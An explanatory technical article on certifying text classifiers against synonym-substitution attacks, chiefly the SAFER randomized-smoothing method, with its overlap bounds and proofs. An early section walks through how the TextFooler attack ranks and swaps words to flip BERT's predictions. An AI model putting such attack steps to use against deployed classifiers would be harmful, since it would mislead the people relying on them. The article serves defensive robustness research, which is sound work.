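# Certifying text classifiers by random synonym substitution

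## Synonym attacks and classification by majority vote

A text classifier assigns a passage of text one label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review. Current classifiers are neural networks trained on labelled examples. They are accurate on ordinary test data but much less accurate on text that someone has edited to fool them. Replacing a few words with near-synonyms often changes the predicted label, even when a human reader would notice no change in meaning.

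Random synonym substitution is a defence against synonym attacks. The defender makes many copies of the incoming sentence, randomly replaces the words in each copy with related words, classifies every copy, and returns the most common label. This majority label is stable enough that, for many sentences, the defender can prove that no permitted synonym swap will change it. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) brought this method to text.

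### An attack on one review

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives this example from a set of film reviews: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The neural network being tested correctly labelled the sentence negative. The paper's attack program, TextFooler, then replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and the network labelled the new sentence positive.

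TextFooler needs only the network's labels and confidence scores, not access to its internals. It deletes each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the confidence drops. For each word, starting with the most influential, it collects up to 50 close neighbours, discards those with a different part of speech or a poor fit to the sentence's overall meaning, and tries the rest. If one of them flips the label, the attack ends. Otherwise, it keeps the one that lowers the confidence most and moves to the next word.

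The attack's success depends heavily on the ranking. On these short film reviews, the attack cut one classifier's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues instead replaced the same proportion of words but picked them at random, accuracy stayed at 68.3%. The classifier therefore handles edits in random places much better than edits in the places an attacker would choose.

Replacing one word with a synonym can change a text classifier's prediction. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that labeled a review negative when its writer had "finally found a movie worse than" another film, but positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

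Ye and colleagues define an attack on a sentence X of L words. Each word x has a synonym set S_x, which contains x itself and the words the attacker may replace it with, and is determined by a similarity score between words. The attacker has a substitution budget of R words and may not insert, delete or reorder words. The attacker's candidates are therefore all the sentences that can be formed from the synonym sets and are within Hamming distance R of X, meaning that they differ from X in at most R positions. The attack succeeds if the classifier gives any candidate a different label from X.

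The review above has 12 words, and TextFooler's version lies at Hamming distance 3 from it. Suppose every word had four synonyms besides itself. With a budget of three, there is one way to change nothing, 48 ways to change one word, 1,056 to change two and 14,080 to change three, which makes 15,185 candidates. With a budget of 12 there are 5¹², about 244 million. The number grows exponentially with the budget, and real reviews are longer. Jia and colleagues calculated that reviews in IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews from the website of that name, have a median of 10³¹ candidates under their word lists and a worst case of 10²⁷¹, far too many to check one by one. Ye and colleagues nevertheless work mainly with the hardest setting, R = L, in which the attacker may change every word at once.

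The definition assumes that synonyms preserve meaning, but researchers disagree about how well real attacks do so. Human judges in the study by Jin and colleagues gave TextFooler's film-review edits an average similarity of 0.91, on a scale where 1 means similar and 0 dissimilar. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) combined human ratings of single swaps with a probabilistic analysis of four attacks, and concluded that between 96% and 99% of the attacks did not preserve meaning. If this is right, a good part of the reported damage comes from bad text rather than fragile classifiers. The mathematics of the defence applies to any synonym sets, but its practical value depends on whether those sets preserve meaning.

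### Measuring the damage, and measuring safety

The 2020 work was motivated by a result about BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that researchers then widely adapted for classification. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to label IMDB reviews as positive or negative. It labeled 91% of test reviews correctly, but only 20.1% under the TextFooler attack. Jin and colleagues had already seen the accuracy of their own copy of BERT fall from 90.9% to 13.6%, although the attack changed only about 6% of the words in each review.

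These numbers are old and BERT is a small model by present standards, but researchers still study the attack. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) includes BERT among its targets and reports that replacing "final" with "ultimate" is one of the edits that work against it on news stories. *S-GBT* (2026), a method for proving robustness, uses essentially the same definition of the attacker, with no limit on how many words may change.

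The 20.1% figure comes from one attack against one classifier. A better search might lower it, and a failed attack does not show that a sentence is safe. Showing that requires a certificate, which is a proof that no allowed substitution changes the label of a particular input. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that it labels correctly and for which it also has a certificate. Accuracy under any attack that keeps to the synonym sets must lie between the two.

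One network that Jia and colleagues trained for certification had a clean accuracy of 81% on IMDB. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines sentences in search of one that fools the classifier, reduced its accuracy to 75.0%. Its certified accuracy was 74.2%, so its true worst-case accuracy lies between those last two figures. A network of the same type that they trained with extra, randomly altered reviews instead scored 35.2% under the genetic attack and had a certified accuracy of 0.3%. This wide gap leaves its worst-case accuracy largely uncertain, since either a stronger attack exists or the proof method was too imprecise to certify all of the network's robustness.

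### One prediction by vote

Random substitution builds a smoothed classifier from an ordinary one, called the base classifier. The defender makes a random copy of a sentence by independently replacing each word with one drawn uniformly from that word's perturbation set, P_x, a list of related words. This list is different from the attacker's synonym set. The vote share of a label is the probability that the base classifier gives that label to a random copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest vote share.

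In this example, only four words in the review about the estranged characters have alternatives. The table shows ten copies of the review, with draws and labels invented for illustration.

| Copy | "contrived" | "situations" | "totally" | "estranged" | Base classifier's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | artificial | settings | wholly | detached | negative |
| 2 | contrived | conditions | fully | removed | negative |
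| 3 | engineered | circumstances | fully | estranged | positive |
| 4 | forced | situations | entirely | alienated | negative |
| 5 | invented | scenarios | totally | distant | negative |
| 6 | artificial | circumstances | completely | separated | negative |
| 7 | designed | settings | wholly | removed | positive |
| 8 | contrived | situations | utterly | detached | negative |
| 9 | engineered | scenarios | entirely | alienated | negative |
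| 10 | forced | conditions | completely | estranged | negative |

Negative wins by eight votes to two, so the prediction is negative. Copy 3 happens to be the sentence TextFooler produced, and it fools the base classifier just as it fooled the original network, but it accounts for only one of the ten votes.

Suppose the attacker submits that sentence instead of the original. The defender makes ten copies, drawing replacements at random from the lists for "engineered", "circumstances" and "fully". Those lists share many words with the lists for "contrived", "situations" and "totally", so the new copies resemble the old ones and the vote is similar, perhaps seven to three. The attacker chooses the sentence but can't control the draws. The overlap between the lists also limits how far any vote share can move, so a wide enough margin proves that no allowed substitution can change the classification.

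Ten copies are enough to illustrate the vote but too few to certify a prediction. A fair coin gives eight or more heads in ten tosses about 5% of the time, so an eight-to-two result is weak evidence that the true vote share is above one half. The smoothed classifier is defined by the probability of each label over all possible copies, which the defender can only estimate from a sample. Ye and colleagues classify 5,000 copies of each review and accept a 1% risk of certifying an input wrongly. Certification therefore takes thousands of runs of the base classifier, while an ordinary prediction takes one.

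The method needs only labels from the base classifier, so it works the same way whatever the network's size and requires no access to its internals. That is probably why the construction is still used with models newer than BERT. *CluCERT* (2025) defines its smoothed classifier in the same way, with random masking and similar words as the source of variation, and applies it to large language models.

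### Noise on images, boxes around words

The idea came from image recognition. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) added a layer of random noise to an image classifier and averaged its scores over many draws. They took the proof from differential privacy, which hides any one person's record in a database by randomising the answers to queries, and treated pixels as the records. If no small set of pixels can shift the averaged scores by much, a small change to the image cannot flip a label whose score leads by enough. Their method worked on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that earlier certification methods could not handle.

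Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, simplified the method and tightened the guarantee. They added Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every pixel of the input, classified the noisy copies and took the majority label. With two classes and a vote share p for the winner, no change to the image smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel differences. At σ = 0.5, a vote share of 0.9 gives a certified radius of about 0.64. They also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. Their explanation for the guarantee is that the large random noise drowns out the small deliberate change. On ImageNet they certified 49% of test images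 against changes of size 0.5.

Words have no close equivalent of this noise. Adding a little noise to a pixel makes it slightly brighter or darker, but adding a little noise to "contrived" does not produce another word. Replacing words at random from the whole vocabulary wrecks the sentence, so Ye and colleagues draw replacements only from related words. This is meant to keep each copy close enough in meaning for the base classifier to label it correctly. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) tests uniform random replacement on a classifier that takes text together with an image. With the image left clean, accuracy dropped from 100% to 75.71% at a text corruption rate of 0.1, and to 3.81% at 0.5.

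Jia and colleagues and, separately, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, had already obtained certificates against word substitution without randomness, by interval bound propagation (IBP). In the version by Jia and colleagues, each word enters the network as a vector, a list of numbers that encodes its meaning. For each position in the sentence, they find the smallest and largest value of every coordinate among the vectors of all permitted substitutes, which gives a box that contains every choice open to the attacker. They then calculate, layer by layer, the smallest and largest value each unit of the network could take. If the correct label wins even under the worst final values, no combination of substitutions can change the prediction. A single calculation covers all 10³¹ sentences, and certifying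 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours.

However, the box also contains many points that correspond to no word, and the bounds get looser with each layer. Jia and colleagues had to train their networks specially to keep the bounds tight, which lowered clean accuracy on IMDB from 89% to 81%. Huang and colleagues used a shallow network for the same reason and called verifying large models an open problem.

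These certificates could not cover BERT because it is far deeper than those networks and splits words into smaller pieces, whereas the certificates start from one vector per word. Huang and colleagues did certify character-level models, so Ye and colleagues slightly overstate the limitation when they say that IBP does not apply to models that work on characters or word pieces. But Huang and colleagues certified against typing errors that replace one character with another and keep the text the same length, which synonyms rarely do. For example, replacing "totally" with "fully" shortens the text by two characters and moves every later character. Random substitution avoids this difficulty because it changes the words before the network receives them, but it needs a good list of replacements for every word in the vocabulary.

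## The attacker's word list and the defender's word list

The method gives every word x two lists, the attacker's synonym set S_x and the defender's perturbation set P_x. Adding words to P_x changes the vote but not which words the attacker can use. If words are added to S_x, a certificate for the original set doesn't cover attacks that use them.

### Synonyms as neighbouring vectors

Ye and colleagues derive both lists from GloVe, a public collection of word vectors that Stanford researchers computed from how often words occur near one another in large amounts of text. They measure how close two words are by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the words' vectors. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle is larger.

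Raw GloVe vectors would make a bad synonym list because antonyms such as "good" and "bad" appear in similar contexts and so have similar vectors. Ye and colleagues adjust the vectors in two ways. Counter-fitting pulls known synonyms together and pushes known antonyms apart. All-but-the-top subtracts the average vector and the few dominant directions, which make unrelated words look more alike than they are. S_x is then the set of words whose cosine similarity to x is at least 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees or less).

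Synonymy in this sense is symmetric. The angle between x and y is the same in either order, so if x is in y's set, y is in x's. But synonymy is not transitive. If b lies 37 degrees from a, and c lies another 37 degrees in the same direction, then a and c are 74 degrees apart and their similarity is 0.28. A word another 37 degrees along would have a negative similarity to a.

For example, five invented words, a to e, have vectors that lie in a plane, each 30 degrees from the next. Neighbours have a similarity of 0.87 and count as synonyms, but words two places apart have a similarity of 0.5 and do not. The attacker may therefore replace a with b, and b with a or c, but not a with c.

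### From chains to perturbation sets

Ye and colleagues call two words "connected synonymously" if a path of words links them and each word on the path is a synonym of the next. B_x is the set of all words connected to x in this way. We call this set the chain of x, although in practice it branches. In the example, all five words share the chain {a, b, c, d, e}, even though the vectors for a and e are 120 degrees apart.

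The perturbation set P_x consists of the K words in B_x with the highest cosine similarity to x, starting with x itself. If B_x has fewer than K words, P_x is all of B_x. The default K is 100.

The overlap q_x measures how much of the defender's list survives the attacker's worst choice. For each synonym x′ of x, the defender counts the words that P_x and P_x′ have in common and divides by the size of P_x. The smallest of these fractions is q_x:

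q_x = min over x′ in S_x of |P_x ∩ P_x′| / |P_x|

With K = 3, the five-word chain gives these values:

| Word | S_x | P_x | Overlap q_x |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | {a, b} | {a, b, c} | 1 |
| b | {a, b, c} | {a, b, c} | 2/3 |
| c | {b, c, d} | {b, c, d} | 2/3 |
| d | {c, d, e} | {c, d, e} | 2/3 |
| e | {d, e} | {c, d, e} | 1 |

If the attacker replaces b with a, the defender draws from the same three words as before, so the overlap is 1. If the attacker replaces b with c, the defender draws from {b, c, d} instead of {a, b, c}. Only b and c are in both sets, so the overlap is 2/3. q_b is the smaller of the two, 2/3. For the word a, q_a = 1 because its only synonym, b, has the same perturbation set. With K = 5, every word has the perturbation set {a, b, c, d, e}, so every overlap is 1.

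P_a contains c, which is not a synonym of a, so the defender can make substitutions that the attacker can't. Similarly, the random noise added to an image has to be large compared with the attacker's change. In a longer, evenly spaced chain, the list for a word near the middle is a window of K words, and replacing the word with a neighbour moves the window by one place. The two windows share K − 1 of their K words, which is 2/3 for K = 3 and 99% for K = 100. But real word vectors have hundreds of dimensions, and a word's synonyms lie on many sides of it, so one substitution can remove many words from the list at once. Because q_x is a minimum, a single outlying synonym is enough to make it low.

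The defender can compute every overlap in advance from the lists alone. Ye and colleagues combine the overlaps for a sentence's words into a limit on how far an attack can move any vote share.

### Why the lists need equal lengths

The theorem behind that limit assumes that P_x and P_x′ have the same number of words whenever x and x′ are synonyms. The construction guarantees this. Any word connected by a path to x′ is also connected to x by a path one step longer, and the reverse holds because synonymy is symmetric. So B_x and B_x′ are the same set. P_x has K words or as many as B_x, whichever is fewer, so its size is the same for every word in the chain.

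Without this condition, the overlap can be badly misleading. Suppose the defender skipped the chains and used the synonym sets as perturbation sets, so that P_a = {a, b} and P_b = {a, b, c}. All of P_a lies inside P_b, so the overlap for a is 1, which suggests that replacing a with b cannot affect the vote. But if the base classifier labels a and b positive and c negative, the vote for positive is 100% on the one-word text "a" and 67% on "b". The drop can be larger with longer lists. If a list of ten words lies inside a list of 100, the overlap is still 1, yet the vote can fall from 100% to 10%, and a certificate based on that overlap would be false.

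The error arises because a word has a one-in-ten chance of being selected from a list of ten but a one-in-100 chance from a list of 100. The proof by Ye and colleagues contains the ratio of the two list lengths. When the lengths are equal, that ratio is 1, and the rest depends only on how many words the lists share.

### Short chains cost nothing

If a chain has at most K words, every word in it has the whole chain as its perturbation set. These sets are identical, so every overlap is 1, and substituting these words does not weaken the certificate, however many of them the sentence contains. The simplest case is a word with no synonyms, which the attacker cannot replace.

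How many words a chain reaches depends on the synonym list. Jia and colleagues followed the chains to their ends in their own list, which covers 50,000 words. One chain contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". Another 24,389 words had no neighbours. That leaves 6,489 words in smaller chains.

With K = 100, random substitution using that list would give about half the vocabulary an overlap of 1 because those words have no synonyms. Up to 13% more would have an overlap of 1 if their chains stay within 100 words. The remaining 38%, in the giant chain, can have an overlap below 1. These are shares of the vocabulary, and the shares of running text could be quite different because some words are far more common than others.

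Counter-fitting pushes "good" away from "bad", but it does not remove every path of small steps between them, as the giant chain shows.

Ye and colleagues did not publish chain sizes for their own list, but their experiments imply that it also has long chains. When they raised K from 250 to 1,000, one classifier's clean accuracy fell from 84.83% to 67.54%. If no chain had more than 250 words, raising K past 250 would not have enlarged the perturbation sets, and a drop of that size would be very hard to explain.

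### Two extremes

At K = 1 each perturbation set contains only the word itself, so all the copies are identical to the original sentence, the vote is unanimous, and the smoothed classifier is the same as the base classifier. The sets of two different words have nothing in common, so every word with a synonym has an overlap of 0. The defender can therefore certify only sentences in which the attacker has no word to replace.

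At the other extreme, K is at least as large as the longest chain, so every word in a chain has the same perturbation set. A sentence and any version of it that the attacker can write then produce the same random copies with the same probabilities, so the smoothed classifier must give them the same label. But with a list like that of Jia and colleagues, the classifier could no longer use the adjective to tell "an excellent film" from "a terrible film".

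Other researchers have achieved the same kind of stability without randomness by giving each group of words a single code before the text enters the classifier. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019) proposed the Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) in *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding*. SEM goes through the vocabulary from the most common word to the rarest. If a word has no code yet, SEM gives it the code of its closest synonym that has one. If none of its synonyms has a code, the word becomes its own code. SEM then gives the word's code to all its synonyms that still lack one. The classifier is trained as usual on the encoded text.

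In the five-word chain, suppose a is the most common word and d the second most common. The program first gives a and its synonym b the code "a". It then gives d and its synonyms c and e the code "d". This makes two groups, {a, b} and {c, d, e}. Replacing a with b doesn't change the code, but replacing b with c does, even though they are also synonyms, so the encoding offers no guarantee against that substitution.

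Wang and colleagues used the ten nearest synonyms within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted GloVe vectors. They chose these values by experiment. Smaller values left out synonyms, and larger ones brought in words that were not close in meaning.

Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, applied the idea to typing errors. They linked two words if one typo could turn either into the same string, as "at" and "aunt" can both become "aut". If each connected group of words, the counterpart of B_x, gets one code, no typo can change a word's code. But this also merges words that share no typo, such as "at" and "about", because other words connect them. Jones and colleagues therefore also built smaller groups by optimising a weighted sum of a stability score and a fidelity score. The stability score falls when a word's typos can lead to several codes, more so for common words.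 The fidelity score falls when several common words share a code. Putting all the weight on stability produces the connected groups again.

Merging whole connected groups worked surprisingly well for typos. Jia and colleagues considered doing the same for synonyms but rejected it because merging the 19,122-word chain would have lost too much information.

List size K controls a similar trade-off in random substitution, but without fixed boundaries. With K = 3 in the five-word chain, replacing b with c changes a third of the defender's list, and so does replacing c with d. No single substitution changes the whole list, whereas with encodings a single substitution can change a word's code entirely. But the defender has to estimate a vote from thousands of copies. Jones and colleagues avoided this because each sentence had only a few possible encodings, so they could run the classifier on all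 of them and calculate the exact accuracy under the worst typos. Their best system averaged 71.3% over six tasks.

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, object that SAFER still connects too many unrelated words and that this hurts accuracy on ordinary text. In their experiments, SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as they increased the amount of substitution to gain robustness. They were promoting a rival method, which adds Gaussian noise to a vector representation of the text instead of replacing words, but their objection is consistent with how SAFER builds P_x. P_x deliberately includes words that are not synonyms of x, and in a long chain the hundredth-nearest word may have little to do with x. Ye and colleagues call their construction heuristic and say that it may not be optimal.

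### Attackers who substitute twice

S_x depends on the word in the original sentence. If an attacker replaces a with b, and then replaces b with c, a synonym of b that is not in S_a, the certificate does not cover the result.

Jia and colleagues adapted their word list from a well-known attack, a genetic algorithm that looked up neighbours in the current, already altered sentence. The algorithm could therefore replace the same word several times and drift away from its original meaning. Jia and colleagues instead calculated all permitted substitutes from the original sentence and banned repeated substitution. The definition Ye and colleagues use has the same effect.

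The damage from a second step depends on the length of the chain. With K = 3, the word a has an overlap of 1, but P_a and P_c share only two of their three words, and P_a and P_d only one. With K = 5, all the lists are the same, and the attacker can move along the chain indefinitely without affecting the vote. A certificate for words in short chains therefore still holds after repeated substitution, but only long chains let an attacker drift far.

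A defender who expects two steps can put every word within two steps of x into S_x and recalculate the overlaps. The chains stay the same, so the lists still have equal lengths. In the example with K = 3, the overlap drops from 1 to 2/3 for a and e, drops from 2/3 to 1/3 for b and d, and stays at 2/3 for c.

### Different lists, different threats

Researchers have certified classifiers against quite different attackers:

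| | Ye and colleagues | Jia and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of synonyms | GloVe after two corrections | Counter-fitted vectors | PPDB, a database of paraphrases |
| Rule | Cosine similarity of at least 0.8 | Eight nearest words, within a distance limit | Pairs that pass a part-of-speech filter |
| Check against the sentence | None | Language model | Part of speech only |
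| Words the attacker may change | All | All | One to six in tests |

The documentation of TextAttack, an open-source library that reimplements published attacks, gives the settings of Jia and colleagues in more detail. A substitute must lie within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 of the original word. It must also not lower the text's log-probability under a language model by more than 5, which would make the passage about 150 times less likely. The model judges this from a window of six words on either side.

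A similarity threshold gives a symmetric relation between words, but taking the eight nearest words does not. A word in a crowded part of the space may be among the eight nearest to an isolated word, yet have eight closer neighbors of its own, so the isolated word is not on its list. If the defender follows links in one direction only, two such words could have different chains, and so perturbation sets of different lengths. Treating every link as two-way solves the problem but makes the attacker slightly stronger than the original list allows.

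The language-model filter only removes candidates, so a certificate against the unfiltered list also holds against the filtered one. But the filter weakens the attacker and raises the reported accuracy. Jia and colleagues certified 74.2% of IMDB reviews with the filter. Zhao and colleagues ran the same method against the same word table without the filter and certified 68.60%. The method certified 79.74% against the list of Ye and colleagues. The three figures come from separate training runs and different test samples, so the lists may not explain the whole difference.

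SAFER's own results varied even more. With BERT as the base classifier, Ye and colleagues certified 87.35% of reviews against their list. Zhao and colleagues also used BERT but got 69.20% for SAFER against Jia and colleagues' table, which they describe as more complicated. They also allowed only a 0.1% risk of a wrong certificate, instead of 1%, but that alone is unlikely to explain a difference of 18 percentage points. Certified accuracies from different papers are therefore comparable only when the papers use the same S_x.

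## How overlapping word lists yield a guarantee

An original sentence and an attacked version of it produce many of the same random copies, and the base classifier gives a copy the same label whichever sentence it came from. Ye and colleagues derive their guarantee from the fraction of copies that the two sentences share.

### Copies that two sentences share

In the five-word chain with K = 3, both words of the sentence "b a" have the perturbation set {a, b, c}. The sentence therefore has nine possible copies, from "a a" to "c c", each with probability 1/9. If an attacker replaces b with c, the first word of each copy comes from {b, c, d}, and the second still comes from {a, b, c}. The attacked sentence, "c a", also has nine possible copies. Six of them begin with b or c, and the original sentence can produce those too. The three that begin with d are new, and the three that began with a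 are no longer possible.

If the base classifier labels all nine copies of "b a" positive, it also labels the six copies shared with "c a" positive. The attacked sentence, "c a", therefore gets at least six positive votes out of nine, however the classifier labels its other three copies.

For a sentence X of any length, the number of possible copies N is the product of the sizes of its words' perturbation sets. The lists for a word and its synonym have equal lengths, so an attacked sentence X′ also has N copies. A copy belongs to both sentences if, at every position, its word is in the perturbation set of the original word and in that of the attacker's word. The fraction of copies that X and X′ share is therefore a product with one factor for each position:

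shared fraction = product over all positions of |P_x ∩ P_x′| / |P_x|

Words that the attacker leaves alone contribute a factor of 1.

Suppose the base classifier gives a certain label to s of the shared copies, u of the copies only X produces, and v of the copies only X′ produces. The label's vote share is (s + u)/N on X and (s + v)/N on X′, so the attack changes it by (v − u)/N. Both u and v are between 0 and the number of copies that each sentence doesn't share with the other, so no label's vote share can change by more than one minus the shared fraction, which is 1/3 in the example.

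Statisticians call this quantity the total variation distance between the two distributions of copies. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under the two distributions. Here the event is that the base classifier assigns a particular label to the copy. The limit covers every possible event, so it holds for any base classifier.

### The attack that changes the most copies

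The overlap q_x already assumes the attacker's worst choice of synonym, so each replaced word contributes a factor of at least q_x. With a budget of R words, the product can't be smaller than the product of the R smallest overlaps in the sentence. One minus that product is the overlap loss:

q_X = 1 − (product of the R smallest overlaps in X)

In their first theorem, Ye and colleagues prove that for every label and every permitted X′, the vote share on X′ differs from the vote share on X by at most q_X. One attack reaches this limit by picking the R words with the smallest overlaps and replacing each with the synonym whose perturbation set has least in common with the word's own.

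The attack that changes the mix of copies most may not be the one that harms a particular base classifier most. A swap that changes 2% of the copies may change many of the classifier's predictions on those copies, while one that changes 20% may change none.

Suppose that in the review about the estranged characters, "totally" has an overlap of 0.90, "contrived" 0.94, "situations" 0.96 and "estranged" 0.97, and that all the other words have an overlap of 1. (These values are invented.) The overlap loss then grows with the attacker's budget:

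| Budget R | Product of the R smallest overlaps | Overlap loss q_X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.846 | 0.154 |
| 3 | 0.812 | 0.188 |
| 4 to 12 | 0.788 | 0.212 |

The attacker gains nothing from replacing more than four words, because replacing a word whose overlap is 1 leaves the copies unchanged.

### The condition for a certificate

Let p_A be the vote share of the winning label on the original sentence and p_B the share of the runner-up. An attack can lower p_A by at most q_X and raise any other label's share by at most q_X. The winner therefore stays ahead under every permitted attack if

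p_A − p_B > 2q_X

Ye and colleagues write Δ_X for the left side minus the right side, so the defender can certify a sentence when Δ_X is positive.

With two labels, p_B is 1 − p_A and the condition becomes p_A > 1/2 + q_X. When there are more labels, the defender can certify some sentences that fail this test by keeping track of the runner-up's share, p_B. For example, if p_A is 0.6, p_B is 0.2 and q_X is 0.15, the gap of 0.4 is larger than 2q_X = 0.3, so the defender can certify the sentence even though p_A is less than 1/2 + q_X = 0.65.

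In the toy chain, "b" has an overlap of 2/3 and "a" an overlap of 1. If the attacker can change both words, the sentence "b a" has an overlap loss of 1/3, so the winner needs a vote share above 5/6. With nine copies, that means at least eight votes. Losing three would leave the winner with five of nine, still a majority. A winner with seven votes could drop to four and lose.

For the sentence "b b", the two overlaps multiply to 4/9, so the overlap loss is 5/9. The winner would need a vote share above 19/18, so even a unanimous vote can't certify the sentence. Replacing both words gives "c c", which shares only four of the nine original copies, and the five new ones could all go to the other label. If the attacker may change only one word, the overlap loss is 1/3 again and a certificate is possible. No classifier can be certified against a budget that brings the overlap loss to one half or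 more, because the gap between the two vote shares must exceed twice the loss and is never larger than 1.

*CluCERT* uses the same test with a different measure of overlap. In each copy it keeps a fixed number s of the sentence's n words and replaces the rest. If an attacker has changed d words, the chance that all d are replaced is C(n − d, s)/C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. *CluCERT* uses γ(1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s)) in place of q_X, where γ is a factor between 0 and 1 that stands for how reliably the replacements preserve meaning. This formula has no term for the overlap between two words' lists of substitutes. It appears to assume that a replaced position gets the same distribution of words whichever word the attacker put there. That is true if the replacement depends only on the surrounding text, but it can fail if the program looks up synonyms of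 the attacker's word. SAFER's q_x accounts for this difference.

### The classifier that reaches the limit

Ye and colleagues prove in their second theorem that the limits in the first are tight, meaning that nobody could improve them without knowing more about the classifier than its vote shares. They construct a base classifier that has the observed vote shares and loses as much as the first theorem allows.

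The sentence "b a" is short enough to write such a classifier out. Suppose the defender finds that seven of the sentence's nine copies get the label positive. One classifier with that result gives the label positive to the three copies that begin with "a" and to four of the six copies shared with the attacked sentence "c a". It labels the other two shared copies negative, along with the three copies of "c a" that begin with "d". Positive gets only four of the nine votes on "c a", so the prediction flips. Another classifier labels "a a" and "a b" negative and every other text positive. It also gives seven positive votes on "b a", but it gives nine on "c a". The seven-to-two vote alone doesn't let the defender tell these classifiers apart, so certifying the sentence would risk a false certificate.

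The general construction follows the same pattern. X* is the attack that changes the most copies, and in the main case p_A is at least q_X. The worst-case classifier gives the winning label to all the copies that only X produces, which are a fraction q_X of the total, and to enough shared copies to reach p_A. It gives the runner-up's label to all the copies that only X* produces and to shared copies that make up a fraction p_B of the total. Any remaining shared copies get some other label. On X, the shares are p_A and p_B, as observed. On X*, the winner's share falls to p_A − q_X and the runner-up's rises to p_B + q_X. Both changes happen in the same attack, so the factor of 2 in the condition is necessary. If p_A is less than q_X, the winner's share can fall to zero because all its copies can lie outside the shared part.

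The appendix of the published proof uses the symbol S_X for the set of random copies, although the main text uses it for the attacker's candidate sentences. The first case of the construction also has an intersection sign where there should be a union sign.

The construction follows a general principle that randomised smoothing takes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the best way to tell two probability distributions apart. According to *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023), the least robust classifier gives the winning label to exactly those copies that are likely around the original input and unlikely around the attacked one. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (2022) calls a certificate based on this lemma the tightest available when the defender knows only the vote shares.

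Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, turn the principle into a knapsack problem, which here means filling a bag to a set weight with items of the lowest total value. Each possible copy is an item. Its weight is its probability under the original sentence, and its value is its probability under the attacked one. The worst-case classifier must fill the bag to a weight of exactly p_A, so it takes items in increasing order of value per unit of weight. Under random synonym substitution, this ratio is 0 for a copy that only X produces and 1 for a shared copy. The copies that only X produces weigh q_X in total, and the remaining p_A − q_X has to come from shared copies, whose value equals their weight. The lowest possible vote share after the attack is therefore p_A − q_X.

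Chen and colleagues also consider classifiers that give each copy a yes or no, and so can't take a fraction of an item. For some kinds of noise, this restriction gives a slightly better certificate. It doesn't improve the certificate here, because every copy of X has the same weight, 1/N, and the vote share is a whole number of copies. The certificate in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, which covers attackers who alter text and an image together, reduces to the same knapsack rule when the attacker leaves the image unchanged.

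The same calculation gives a limit for random masking, where the defender hides each word behind a placeholder with probability β. If the attacker changes d words, the original and attacked sentences produce the same copies only when all d are hidden, which happens with probability β^d. Chen and colleagues obtain a lower limit of p_A − (1 − β^d), which is SAFER's formula with β in place of every overlap. To match an overlap of 0.99, the defender would have to hide 99% of the words, whereas synonym substitution replaces them with related words and so leaves the base classifier much more information. However, masking also covers an attacker who may use any word.

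Ye and colleagues reach p − q_X by a more algebraic route, where p is the vote share of any one label. They consider every function that scores each copy between 0 and 1 and whose average over the copies of X is p, and they look for the lowest average such a function can have over the copies of an attacked sentence. A Lagrange multiplier λ, in effect a price on departing from p, reduces the problem to finding the largest value over λ ≥ 0 of

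(p − q_X)·λ − (1 − q_X)·max(λ − 1, 0)

If p is greater than q_X, this expression rises until λ = 1 and never rises after that, so its largest value is p − q_X. If p is smaller than q_X, it falls from the start, and its largest value is 0.

This argument also shows how to correct the limit when two lists have different lengths. If an attacked sentence has N′ copies instead of N, the lower limit for that sentence is (p − q)·N/N′, where q is the fraction of the original's copies that the attacked sentence lacks. For example, suppose P_a = {a, b}, P_b = {a, b, c}, and the classifier labels a and b positive. Replacing a with b then gives p = 1, q = 0 and N/N′ = 2/3, so the limit is 67%, which equals the positive share of the vote after the replacement.

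### What "tight" assumes

Cohen and colleagues distinguish two senses in which their guarantee for images can be tight. In the weaker sense, which also applies to Ye and colleagues' theorem, some base classifier with the observed vote shares fails just beyond the certified limit. In the stronger sense, the defender's actual classifier fails there. Cohen and colleagues show that the stronger sense holds for a two-class linear classifier under Gaussian noise. They also construct a classifier whose smoothed prediction is the same for every input, although its vote shares justify only an arbitrarily small certified radius.

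A sentence without a certificate may still be safe. An attacker can turn the sentence "b b" only into sentences made from a, b and c, and the randomly substituted copies of those sentences contain only the words a, b, c and d, which makes 16 possible texts. If the base classifier labels all 16 positive, no attack can change the prediction, but the vote on "b b" alone can never prove that.

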